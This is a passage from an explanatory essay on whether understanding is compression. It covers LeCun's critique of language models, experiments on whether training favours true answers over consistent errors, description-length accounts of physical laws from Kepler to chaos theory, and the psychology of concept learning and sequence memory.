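LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the system turns the scene into an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details, and another part predicts how that representation will change. This is lossy compression of the kind the information bottleneck describes, except that no one supplies a target. The system could predict perfectly by representing every scene the same way, so such designs need an extra rule that forces them to keep information.

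The argument is weaker for text than for video, because writers have already left out most details like the leaves. A person describing the film would just say that a stone fell. But writers also rarely mention what every reader knows, such as the fact that unsupported objects fall. In the keynote, LeCun says that infants take about nine months to learn this. He also wants systems that can predict the results of their own actions, and a model can't practise that on text somebody else wrote.

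As evidence, LeCun pointed out in Seoul in October 2026 that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, which he takes to show a huge gap between understanding language, "which turns out to be easy", and understanding the real world (Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, gives the full remarks). Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reports from the same event that he thinks language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video but lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect. Robots are an imperfect test of this. Clearing a table requires fine control of a body, and a system could understand why a plate breaks without being able to carry one. A more direct test is whether a network that predicts physical events has learned the laws behind them, as researchers have tried to find out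 with transformers trained on orbits. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.)

### Errors belong in the shortest code

These three arguments rest on the premise that training rewards a short code for the text, whatever the text contains. The shortest code for people's writing therefore has to cover their mistakes, invented stories and favourite phrases.

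Suppose that 1,000 web pages answer the same yes-or-no question, and that 900 of them are right and 100 are wrong. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 90% needs 469 bits to encode the answers, as with the biased coin. A model that assigns it a probability of 99% needs 677 bits. The second model is closer to the truth, but it is worse at predicting what people write, and training would move it towards 90%.

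Sutskever thinks that predicting text well requires a model of the processes behind it. Someone who agrees can reply that people's mistakes are part of the world too, and that a model could learn both the right answer and which kinds of writers get it wrong. That is possible, but the training objective still doesn't mark which answer is true. If models do tend to give true answers, it must be because those answers are easier to predict or shorter to encode.

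### Problems with two answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training has any such preference. He trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In one version of the data, the errors were random, so the wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. In another, they followed a consistent false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets, which gives 2x + 5.

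An ideal learner that minimises description length should prefer correct answers to random errors, but have little preference between the true rule and a consistent false one. If each problem has 12 equally likely errors, recording which one occurred takes about 3.6 bits, or about 18,000 bits for all 5,000 problems. A consistent false rule takes only a few bits to state and predicts every wrong answer.

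Researchers usually measure such a preference by checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one incorrect solution. This is misleading when there are several possible errors. A model with no overall preference for correct answers could give half its probability to the correct answer and divide the other half equally among 12 wrong ones. Each wrong answer would get about 4%, so the correct answer would be 12 times as probable in every comparison.

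Krestnikov instead listed every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced and added up their probabilities. He then calculated the correct solution's share of the total:

P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)).

Since each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, a model that simply matches these frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the error can take. The averages over four training runs were:

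| Weights in the model | Pairs won against random errors | Correct share against all random errors | Correct share against the consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Under the corrected measure, only the largest model favors correct answers, and not by much, whereas the usual measure suggests that even the smallest does. A second collection of problems gave a share of 59.4% at the largest size. The low shares for small models don't mean that they favor errors, because small models also assign probability to answers that never appeared. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no wrong answers, the share should have been 100%, but the smallest model reached only 64.1%, while the largest reached 99.7%.

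Against the consistent false rule, no model preferred the truth. The shares are slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%. How often each answer appears matters much more. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of them. (Pairs are a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution.)

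### Predictable errors and two withdrawn experiments

Krestnikov then varied how easily a model could learn which error would appear. The wrong answer to a multiplication was the right answer plus a number from a fixed table of ten. In the easiest case, the last digit of one of the multiplied numbers determined which number was added. If a 4 meant "add 6", then 12 × 14 would come out as 174 instead of 168. He trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights and always scored them against the same set of possible errors.

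The correct answer's share of the probability fell as the errors became easier to predict. It was 54.5% to 56.8% when the errors were random, about 48% or 49% when the model had to add two or three digits to find the right entry, and 43.1% to 44.7% when the last digit determined the error. The lower share may mean that the models' answers had become less certain, and it doesn't show that the false answer had become the more probable one. In the 474-million-weight model, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the error that the rule picked out.

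Krestnikov hoped to show that compression explains the preference for truth, but he withdrew both experiments he had designed for this. In one, he replaced the single false rule with several and chose among them at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the correct answer's success rate in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%. An earlier version of the paper treated this as evidence that the extra bits needed to record the choice of rule counted against the errors. But the correct answer's share of the total probability stayed at about 48%, so the second rule had only split the wrong answers' probability in two.

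The other experiment used one false rule, and Krestnikov varied how many numbers a model had to store to follow it, from 1 to 64. If models tend to learn whatever takes fewer bits to describe, their correct share should have risen as the false rule got longer. The largest model's share did rise, from 55.6% to 71.8%, when correct answers were compared only with the error that appeared in the data. But it fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when they were compared with all the errors the rule could have produced.

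He now treats compression as the study's motivation, not as something the study measured. An error that is easy to predict also takes fewer bits to store once the model has learned the rule, so the results are consistent with a preference for shorter codes but don't isolate that preference. The simplest rule in the last experiment was a single consistent error that changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Models of every size still preferred the correct answer more than 50% of the time, an exception that remains unexplained.

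The experiments therefore support the sceptics' premise better than they support any explanation of it. In most of the cases Krestnikov built, a consistent falsehood did as well as the truth. But his models were much smaller than commercial ones and learned only a narrow kind of mathematics, and he makes no claims about how larger systems behave.

### The world as a cross-check

One reply is that real text differs from these problems because everyone who writes about the world describes the same one. Correct accounts therefore agree, while wrong ones often differ from each other. Krestnikov's results give this some support. When he included four different random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would have given the correct solution 20%, but the 86-million-weight model gave it 36.1%.

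This doesn't help against an error that many people share, but facts are also connected to one another. Someone who believes that 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x equals 2x + 5 can check it by setting x to 1. The original expression gives 17, while 2x + 5 gives 7. If a collection of text includes enough checks like this, a model that relies on the false rule has to use extra bits to encode the results that the rule gets wrong. Similarly, a model that encoded the web on the assumption that the Earth is flat would do badly on time zones, eclipses and flight times.

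Krestnikov added checks that linked the falsely solved problems to other tasks. The smallest model then favored the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%, and the largest in 60.5%, up from 51.4%. He measured this only by comparing pairs, which had given him misleading results before, so the finding is suggestive at best.

If the reply is right, a model should be most reliable about things that many other facts depend on. It would follow the majority where few facts depend on a belief, as with a misquotation that everyone repeats. Cross-checks wouldn't catch a change that leaves all the connections intact, either. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with every name consistently replaced, so that "France" became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the true version in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Like the octopus with its swapped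 fruits, they had little evidence in the text of which name belonged to which country.

### A result found in no text

Another reply is that models now produce results nobody had written down. Suppose we place n points on a plane and count the pairs exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that the best arrangements do only slightly better, with the number of pairs staying below any fixed power of n above 1, however close to 1, once n is large enough. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The technology site The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

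This disproof is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model is a blurry copy of the web, since the web didn't contain it. Chiang suggests that chatbots fill gaps by interpolation, using the text on either side of a gap to estimate what is missing. A sceptic could say that the proof combined existing techniques in this way, but most human proofs combine existing techniques too. The result is consistent with LeCun's view, since he already grants that predicting the next token works well for mathematics and coding. A mathematical text can state everything that a proof depends on, while a description of a kitchen is rarely so complete.

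However, the disproof is weak evidence about next-word prediction itself, because the model was almost certainly trained extensively after that stage. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics, rewarding correct answers. A correct answer earns the full reward even if nobody has written it before, while a common mistake earns nothing. This gives the model a signal that separates true answers from common ones, which the sceptics say text lacks. The signal also resembles the unit tests that Bender and Koller accept as partial grounding.

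In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against inferring that language models do nothing but predict tokens from the fact that developers first train them to do that. They call this the redescription fallacy, and one of their reasons is that later training optimises the models for other things. For the same reason, it is a mistake to credit next-word prediction with everything a finished model can do. Pre-training on next-word prediction must have contributed a lot, since a network with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof and so would have almost no rewards to learn from. To find out how much it contributed, researchers would have to give the same problem to the model from before the later training, with as many attempts and as much computing time.

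## Whether physical laws compress the data

Mach and Chaitin both treat a law of nature as a short substitute for a long list of facts, but people who use this example seldom count the bits. Real measurements never agree with a law exactly, so anyone who wants to recover them must also store their deviations from the law.

### A falling ball

Suppose a camera photographs a ball 1,000 times at equal intervals as it falls 100 metres, and a computer stores each height to about a tenth of a millimetre. There are about a million possible heights, so each stored height takes 20 bits and the whole record takes 20,000 bits.

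According to the law of fall, a falling object's height after time t is a − b × t × t, where a is the starting height and b is half the acceleration due to gravity. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a program that searches through formulas and ranks them by total description length. In his count, a formula made of k symbols of n different kinds takes k log₂ n bits, plus the bits needed for the values of its adjustable numbers. The law of fall has seven symbols of four kinds (minus, times, t and adjustable numbers), so it takes 14 bits. Stating a and b at 20 bits each brings the total to 54, so 100 bits is a generous allowance for the law.

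If the camera's errors range over about 6 millimetres, or 64 steps, each error takes 6 bits. The law and the errors together then take 6,100 bits, a compression rate of about 30%.

Much of this saving doesn't depend on the law. Someone who didn't know it could predict each height by assuming that the ball will move as far in the next interval as it did in the last one. The ball's speed hardly changes in a few thousandths of a second, so the prediction is good. But the prediction combines the errors of several readings, which adds about 1.3 bits per reading if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

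| Description | Model cost | Data cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw heights | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| "It moves as far as it did last time" | About 100 | About 7,300 | About 7,400 |
| The law of fall, with the errors | 100 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| The law of fall alone (lossy) | 100 | Not kept | 100 |

The rule of thumb therefore achieves about nine tenths of the saving. But it is much worse at predicting further ahead. Its prediction of where the ball will be a second later is wrong by about 5 metres, whereas the law gives the whole fall from the starting height. This advantage of the law adds little to the saving when the readings are closely spaced.

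### Brahe, Kepler and Newton

Brahe's tables of the planets are like the raw heights. Recording a planet's position around the sky to the nearest arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, takes about 14.4 bits. The tables need no bits to describe a model, but each new position takes another 14.4 bits, and they cover only the nights on which somebody observed.

Compressing the data with Kepler's laws requires storing the model too. Each planet needs seven numbers: two for the size and shape of its ellipse, three for the ellipse's orientation in space, one for the period and one for the planet's position on a given date. Kepler's third law relates the period to the size of the orbit, so one constant replaces the separate periods of the six planets Kepler knew.

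Kepler's laws greatly reduce the number of bits needed to record the data. If Brahe's errors ran to 2 arcminutes either way, recording each error would take about 2.3 bits, compared with 14.4 for the full position. Kepler had earlier abandoned a circular orbit for Mars because it missed some of Brahe's positions by 8 arcminutes. Errors of up to that size take about 4.1 bits each. An ellipse needs no more numbers than an off-centre circle, so it saves nearly 2 bits per position while adding almost nothing to the model. The laws also give positions for any date, but each new planet still needs its own numbers.

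On Brahe's tables alone, Newton's theory might well give a longer total description than Kepler's. It still needs six numbers for each planet, three for position and three for velocity, and it needs masses too. It shortens the encoding of the data by including the planets' pulls on one another, which Kepler's ellipses leave out, but many of those effects are too small to save much over twenty years of observations made without a telescope.

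The advantage of Newton's theory of gravity comes from the range of data it covers. A ball near the ground falls 4.9 metres in its first second. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth, so by the inverse-square law its acceleration towards the Earth should be 3,600 times smaller. It should therefore fall 4.9 metres in a minute, and it does. The same measurement of the falling ball thus also gives the Moon's motion, and the same theory covers comets and tides. The unification accounts emphasise this kind of gain.

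Astronomers have sometimes benefited from lengthening the model. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from its calculated path by more than astronomers' errors could explain. Adding an unseen planet to the model would take seven numbers, or about 140 bits at 20 bits each, but would remove the need to record a growing list of deviations. In 1846, observers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. He later proposed another planet to account for a small drift in Mercury's orbit. That planet could also have saved bits in describing Mercury's recorded positions, but nobody ever found it, and general relativity eventually explained the drift.

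### McAllister's objection

McAllister (2003), in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, denies that laws compress measurements. Every reading depends partly on disturbances such as friction, dirt, vibration and changes of temperature. He argues that these follow no pattern, so a set of raw readings has no description shorter than itself. He thinks people believe otherwise because they have in mind data that scientists have already cleaned up. On his view, a law picks out a pattern that the readings show with a certain amount of noise.

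His examples include a formula that Johann Balmer found in the 1880s for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen. As Wheeler (2019) recounts in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, the formula matched Balmer's data to one part in 40,000, which McAllister considers impressive but not a compression. Counting the bits suggests that it is one. Agreement that close means the formula supplies about 15 bits of each wavelength, or about 60 for the four visible lines Balmer started with. On Desmond's way of counting, the formula and its constant take roughly 45 bits, so the formula compresses the data slightly, and every further line in the series saves about 15 bits more.

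Twardy, Gardner and Dowe replied to McAllister in 2005 that noisy data can still be compressed as long as the noise is smaller than the full range of the readings. The falling ball example meets this condition because 6 of the 20 bits in each reading are noise. They also cited dozens of published cases, on subjects from protein structure to wildfires, in which researchers had compressed real data by storing a pattern and the deviations from it.

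Pence, Seaman and White (2009), in *Lossless Astronomical Image Compression and the Effects of Noise*, found that the amount of noise in a telescope image largely determines how far it can be compressed. A good algorithm compresses an image with 16 bits per pixel, about 6 of them noise, to about 7 bits per pixel. This refutes the claim that raw data are incompressible, but it doesn't show that physical laws account for the compression, because one of their best algorithms stores the differences between neighbouring pixels and uses no astronomy.

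McAllister answered in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data* (2005) that an infinite set of readings would need an infinite list of errors, so the message would be no shorter. He also objected that a list of errors still has an entry for every reading, and he called this "enumerative compression" rather than algorithmic compression.

Neither answer succeeds. Any code that has to list errors needs infinitely many bits for an infinite record, but using the law still reduces the bits per reading from 20 to about 6, however long the record is. Wheeler replies instead that the universe may be finite, which makes the argument depend unnecessarily on cosmology. As for the list of errors, Kolmogorov complexity counts any program that prints the data, including one that stores a law and a list of errors. If such a program is 6,100 bits long and prints a 20,000-bit record, the record isn't algorithmically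 random.

Twardy, Gardner and Dowe are therefore right about lossless compression. McAllister is right that a law on its own is a lossy description, since the 100 bits of the law of fall would reproduce hardly any of the camera's readings exactly. His view also fits how scientists treat the errors, which take up more than 98% of the 6,100 bits and mostly reflect the camera, not the ball. Balmer, for example, trusted his formula more than older measurements and went on to correct them with it.

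### Starting conditions

A law also needs inputs. Snell's law, the law of refraction that Mach admired, gives the angle at which light leaves a surface from the angle at which it arrived, but it doesn't shorten the list of arrival angles, which the experimenter chose. In *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity*, Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017) use this example to separate what a law compresses from what it takes as given, and argue that in many systems the starting conditions contain most of the information.

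The logistic map is a simple case. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and keep applying the rule

next x = r·x(1 − x), with r = 4.

Starting values of 0.3 and 0.301 lead to 0.45 and 0.72 after eight steps. A small error doubles at each step on average, so we need about one more bit of the starting value to calculate one step further with the same precision.

Suppose we record only whether x is above or below one half at each of 1,000 steps. For almost any starting value, the record is like a run of fair coin flips and takes about 1,000 bits, even if we know the law. A few starting values are exceptions, such as 0.75, from which x never moves. Now suppose we record x to 20 bits at each step. The raw record takes 20,000 bits, but we can reproduce all of it from the law and a starting value specified to about 1,020 bits, which together take about 1,100 bits, a saving of nearly 95%.

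Chibbaro and Vulpiani work with an even simpler rule, which doubles a number and drops the whole-number part. (The logistic map at r = 4 is the same rule in other variables.) In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point, so the later values come from digits already in the starting value. They use this to correct the physicist Paul Davies, who had written that chaotic systems can't be compressed. The law of such a system may be very short, but the starting condition resists compression. Three bodies that attract one another usually move chaotically too, so as the record of their motion gets longer, it eventually needs more and more bits for the starting positions, even though Newton's laws stay the same length.

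A law can still be informative when it can't predict the details. In the long run, x spends about 41% of its time below 0.1 or above 0.9. Knowing this saves only about a third of a bit per reading, but it may be what someone studying the system wants to know. Chibbaro and Vulpiani make a similar point about turbulence. Physicists accept the standard equations because they give good short-term predictions and the right averages, even though nobody can follow every swirl in a turbulent fluid for long.

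A forecaster could try to do without physical laws by searching a long record for a past state that closely resembles the present one and predicting that what followed it will happen again. Finding a match to within about 1% in a system with six independent variables would take a record of roughly a trillion states, and each further variable multiplies this by 100. A table of past observations is a reasonable substitute for the law of fall, but it can't replace the laws of a complicated system.

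### Laws as the best compression

Wheeler proposes that an algorithm counts as a law of nature if, and only if, it belongs to the best compression of everything there is to observe. This is stronger than the claim that laws compress data. The proposal defines what a law is without offering a way to find laws, so it could be true even if nobody ever learns what that compression is.

Wheeler replies to McAllister that disturbances look patternless only when viewed narrowly. A gust of wind is noise in the record of the ball, but the gust obeys the laws of fluids, and a description of the whole universe would cover both. His example is Rule 30, studied by Wolfram, which turns cells in a row on or off according to their previous states and those of their neighbours. Starting from a single cell, it produces very irregular patterns. This shows that a short program could produce an irregular world,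 but not that one produced ours. Wheeler explains scientists' simpler laws as deliberate lossy compression. For example, the usual formula for a pendulum's swing leaves out friction and air resistance, which engineers can add when they need to.

Some quantum events may be fundamentally random, which seems to threaten the proposal. Wheeler answers that the laws would then be probabilistic and would probably compress the data only in a lossy way. He concedes more than he needs to, because a probabilistic law can also compress data losslessly. For example, knowing that a coin lands heads 90% of the time lets us encode 1,000 flips in about 469 bits on average.

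It is harder to say which parts of the best compression are laws. The planets all go round the Sun in the same direction, and stating this once saves about a bit for each planet. Newton noticed the pattern but attributed it to how the planets started out, not to a law. Some comets go the other way. Wheeler treats starting conditions as extra data that the algorithms work on. But counting bits doesn't determine where the algorithm ends and the data begin, because a programmer can move information from one to the other without changing the total much.

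### Laws that require randomness

Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws*, connect laws and compression in almost the opposite way. A law that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads ordinarily allows any sequence of flips, even heads for ever. In one of their two approaches, a probabilistic law restricts which histories are physically possible. An infinite sequence of flips must have the right long-run frequency and be algorithmically random, so heads for ever is impossible. For a fair coin, this means no program can shorten any opening stretch of the sequence by more than some fixed number of bits.

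Such a law doesn't compress the flips, but it implies that no other rule will, which would save people from looking for one. For the 90% coin, a law of this kind would provide a code of 0.469 bits per flip and rule out any code that does better in the long run.

Barrett and Chen's approach also helps with a problem for David Lewis's theory of laws, on which Wheeler's is partly modelled. For Lewis, the laws belong to the summary of the world that best balances simplicity and information, and a probabilistic law fits better when it gives a higher probability to what happens. But if a fair coin is flipped infinitely often, the correct law gives the actual sequence a probability of zero, which corresponds to an infinite code length. Barrett and Chen can ask instead whether the sequence is random by the standard of the law. However, any finite record passes this test, since even a thousand heads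 in a row could be the start of a random sequence. The stricter law is therefore no easier to refute by experiment than the ordinary one.

### Beyond the record

A bit count measures how much of a record a law accounts for and whether a more complicated law justifies its extra length. Desmond has used it on the expansion of the universe, gravity in galaxies and the field that may have driven the universe's earliest expansion. In each case his program found many formulas that scored better than the standard ones. That is useful, but physicists still have to choose among those formulas. The standard account of the expansion comes from general relativity, which also explains Mercury's orbit, and a score based only on the expansion data doesn't reflect this.

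The falling ball has the same limitation. The law of fall assumes constant acceleration, while under Newton's inverse-square law, the ball accelerates slightly more as it nears the ground. Over 100 metres, the difference is about half a millimetre, and adjusting the constants hides most of it. The camera's errors are several times larger, so Newton's law saves practically nothing on this record and takes longer to state. But a ball dropped from 6,400 kilometres up would start falling with only a quarter of the acceleration it has near the ground. Someone who chose a law by how well it compressed the camera's record would get this badly wrong. A similar worry led researchers to examine neural networks trained on orbits.

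More data can fix this, since Newton's law makes up for its extra length once the record includes the Moon. Counterfactuals are more difficult. *Laws of Physics* (Chen, 2023) connects laws with explanation, possibility and what would have happened in other circumstances. If the Earth had the same size but twice the mass, a ball would fall with twice the acceleration, but no record contains that fall. A code assigns lengths even to records that nobody will ever make, so it has implications for what might have happened, but its score depends only on the actual record. Two codes can therefore get the same score while implying completely different things about the heavier Earth.

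## Whether human concepts are short codes

The law of fall is a short description of a falling ball even if nobody knows the law. Whether the concepts in people's heads are also short descriptions is a separate question. Psychologists have studied it by measuring how hard people find it to learn categories with short and long definitions, how well they remember regular and irregular sequences, and how efficiently languages categorise colours and relatives.

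### Six ways to divide eight objects

An experimenter has eight objects, each black or white, square or triangular, and large or small. The experimenter picks four as a category, and a learner has to work out which four. There are 70 ways to pick them, but many are the same rule with the features swapped, such as "black things" and "large things". Grouping these together leaves six types, which Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied in 1961. People found Type I easiest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and then Type VI.

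Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), proposed that how hard a category is to learn depends on the length of the shortest logical formula for it. He measured length in literals, counting each mention of a feature, such as "black" or "not black", as one.

"Black things" is a Type I category. Its four members (large black squares, small black squares, and so on) have three features each, so listing them in full takes 12 literals. But shape and size don't affect membership, so the formula shrinks to "black", one literal.

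A category of Type II might contain the black squares and the white triangles. The full list again takes 12 literals, and size again makes no difference, so we can shorten the list to "(black and square) or (white and triangular)". This has four literals, and we can't drop any of them. Half of the black objects are in the category and so are half of the white ones, so we can't use colour alone to tell whether an object belongs, and the same is true of shape.

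Feldman calculated lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 for the six types, which match the order of difficulty exactly. He then tested 41 types of category, with three or four features and two to four members, on 215 people. They looked at pictures of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. For 10 to 20 seconds, a screen showed which amoebas belonged to a new species and which didn't. The participants then had to sort the same amoebas one at a time.

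People made more mistakes when the formula was longer. They also did better when the smaller group was labelled "examples". Together, the two effects explained about half of the variation in scores. Formula length can't explain the labelling effect, because a category and its opposite always have formulas of the same length. For instance, "black and square" has two literals, and so does its opposite, "white or triangular". Feldman thinks the labelling effect is why earlier researchers found "and" rules easier to learn than "or" rules.

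The harder categories don't contain more information than the easier ones. If all 70 categories are equally likely, the best code gives each of them about 6.1 bits. A list of yes-or-no answers for the eight objects takes only 8 bits, while a formula with ten literals, each chosen from six possibilities, takes about 26. The formulas are a good code only for someone who expects most categories to follow simple rules. Feldman's results are therefore evidence that people have a simplicity bias, though this bias leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

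Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called this an important result in a restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, then tested regular and highly irregular two-dimensional categories and found that description length again gave a good account of how well people learned them.

### Formulas that were too long

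Finding the shortest formula is hard, so Feldman used approximate methods, and some of his formulas weren't the shortest. One category of Type III contains the large black objects and the small squares. Feldman's formula for this type has six literals, but "(large and black) or (small and square)" has only four. Ronaldo Vigo published corrections of this kind in 2006. The corrected lengths for the six types are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10, so Types II and III are tied, although people had found Type II easier. Vigo concluded that formula length doesn't predict the classic order of difficulty.

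A defender could shorten Type II to two literals by adding a connective that means "one or the other but not both". But the same connective would shorten Type VI to three literals. Its members have an odd number of the features black, square and large, and joining those three features with the new connective picks out exactly those members. The hardest type to learn would then have one of the shortest formulas. As with the Sheffer stroke, how simple a concept is depends on which connectives we start with.

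Geoffrey Goodwin and Philip Johnson-Laird proposed in 2011 that people store categories as mental models, or separate possibilities, rather than as formulas, and that a category's difficulty depends on how many models a person has to keep in mind. For example, "black squares" and "white triangles" are two possibilities. If we merge possibilities wherever a feature is irrelevant, the six types need 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 models. The number of models is still a kind of description length, measured in whole possibilities, and this simple count also fails to separate Types II and III.

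However, the order of difficulty is less stable than these theories assume. Members of a Type IV category have at least two of three features, such as black, square and large, so they resemble one another as members of a family do. In *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, Kurtz (2005) found that Type II was no longer easier than Type IV when the objects were harder to analyse into separate features. Kurtz and colleagues (2013) reported eight more experiments, with results ranging from the classic advantage for Type II to no difference to an advantage for Type IV. Their results also suggested that putting the features into words affects which type is easier. Each type's formula stayed the same length throughout, so formula length can't explain why the order changed.

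### Remembering examples instead of rules

According to exemplar theories, people remember individual examples instead of forming a rule. They put a new object in the category whose remembered examples it most resembles. On this view, a concept is more like the printed table of falling stones than the formula.

A simple version of the context model, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer published in 1978, shows how this can work. Suppose a person remembers all eight objects, and each feature on which two objects differ divides their similarity by four. The probability that the person puts an object in a category is proportional to the object's total similarity to the category's members. If the category is "black things", a black object has a total similarity of 1 + ¼ + ¼ + 1/16, or about 1.56, to the black objects and a quarter of that to the white ones. The person therefore sorts it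 correctly 80% of the time.

By the same calculation, this person gets 68% right on Type II and 75% on Type IV, which is the wrong way round for the classic result. But people can also shift their attention. Someone who ignores size can look more carefully at colour and shape, so that a difference in either one cuts similarity to an eighth. That raises the score on Type II to 80%. It doesn't help with Type IV, where all three features matter. With attention placed as well as possible, the scores follow the classic order:

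| Type | Example of a category | Feldman's length | Shortest length | Exemplar model, equal attention | Exemplar model, best attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Black | 1 | 1 | 80% | 98% |
| II | Black squares, white triangles | 4 | 4 | 68% | 80% |
| III | Large and black, or small and square | 6 | 4 | 74% | 74% |
| IV | At least two of black, square and large | 6 | 5 | 75% | 75% |
| V | Black, but with the colours swapped for small triangles | 6 | 6 | 69% | 71% |
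| VI | An odd number of black, square and large | 10 | 10 | 61% | 61% |

So a model with no rules can reproduce the order that Feldman explained by rule length. It also suggests why Type II loses its advantage when people can't easily separate the features, since they then can't ignore the irrelevant one. The model still compresses in one respect, because a person who ignores size discards information irrelevant to the category.

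Experiments may also favour exemplar theories because participants have very little to learn. *Prototypes in the Mist* (Smith and Minda, 1998) points out that researchers had concentrated on small categories that were hard to tell apart, and on how people performed at the end of training. Someone who has seen the same few objects many times may well remember them all and so not need a summary.

More recent theories treat rules, typical examples and stored instances as different results of the same compression. Imel and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, describe ideal concepts as lossy codes and report that these codes fit human behaviour in three well-known experiments. MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, take a related approach, in which a learner groups examples to maximise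 the probability of all those seen so far. Their model fits three sets of results from 1977 to 1998 at least as well as four earlier models, including the context model. One principle covers an impressive range of results, but if models with and without explicit compression can fit the same few experiments about equally well, those experiments can't establish which kind of concept people have.

### Sequences of tones

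Studies of memory give a clearer test, because researchers can vary how much people have to hold in mind. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) played people sequences made from two tones, A and B. After hearing a sequence several times, participants had to press a button whenever one of its tones was wrong. The researchers expected people to be slower and less accurate with sequences that were harder to compress.

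To measure this, they wrote a small language with instructions for staying on the same tone, changing to the other one, and repeating something a given number of times. Repetitions can contain other repetitions, so AABBAABBAABBAABB becomes "do the following eight times: play a tone twice, then change". Each instruction adds to the length of the description, and so does each digit needed to write the number of repetitions. The description above has a length of 6, as do the descriptions of eight As followed by eight Bs and of a simple alternation of A and B. The description of the most irregular of their 16-tone sequences has a length of 23.

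Across ten sequences of 16 tones, the correlation between description length and performance, measured by speed and errors combined, was 0.98. In the most irregular sequences, people noticed only 41% of the wrong tones. The three regular sequences above were about equally easy, as the language implies, although one changes tone 15 times and another only once.

People might also notice a wrong tone just because it makes an unusual transition, such as a B straight after an A in a sequence where As usually come in long runs. The researchers therefore calculated the surprisal of each wrong tone from the transitions in the sequence, and checked whether cost still made a difference once they allowed for this:

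| Tones in the sequence | Extra time per unit of cost |
|---|---|
| 16 | 52 ms |
| 12 | 24 ms |
| 8 | 11 ms |
| 6 | 1 ms (no reliable effect) |

People can hold roughly seven items in mind without special effort, so they could have remembered six tones as they were. The length of a sequence's shortest description has an effect when the sequence is too long to remember this way. The effect also appeared when the researchers replaced the tones with visual signals, so it doesn't depend on hearing.

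Planton and colleagues also compared their measure with six others. One counts the new strings that a Lempel-Ziv file compressor finds as it reads a sequence. It did badly, partly because it cannot represent a repeated pattern as a repetition. Another, an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, rises too steeply with length. It gives every 12-tone sequence about twice the complexity of any 6-tone one, but people did about as well with AAAAAABBBBBB as with ABAAAB.

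The best predictor of performance was a version of the researchers' own measure, modified so that it never splits a run of identical tones. In their language, the shortest description of ABBAAB has length 5 and treats the sequence as AB, BA, AB, which splits both the two Bs and the two As. People seem to group identical tones first and only then look for patterns, which leads to a description of length 9. If this is right, people do compress sequences, but they often settle for a description that is longer than necessary.

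The researchers chose the longer sequences themselves, which could have favoured their language, but their measures still did better than the alternatives when they tested all the suitable sequences of six and eight tones. People's ratings of complexity were less favourable. For 12-tone sequences, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.61 with description length, but −0.85 with the number of symmetrical stretches, which make a sequence seem simpler. Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues have since looked for signs of the same compression in brain recordings (*Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, 2023).

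Experiments on chunking, in which people group several items and remember them as one, suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes a study by Brady and colleagues in which people saw four circles for one second, each with two rings of different colours. Some colour pairs appeared more often than others. People remembered colours from the frequent pairs better, and the estimated number of colours they could hold in mind rose during the experiment. A good code would use fewer bits for frequent pairs, leaving room for more of them. But someone who remembers a red outer ring and has learned that red usually goes with blue could also guess the inner ring's colour without having stored it more compactly.

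### Names for colours

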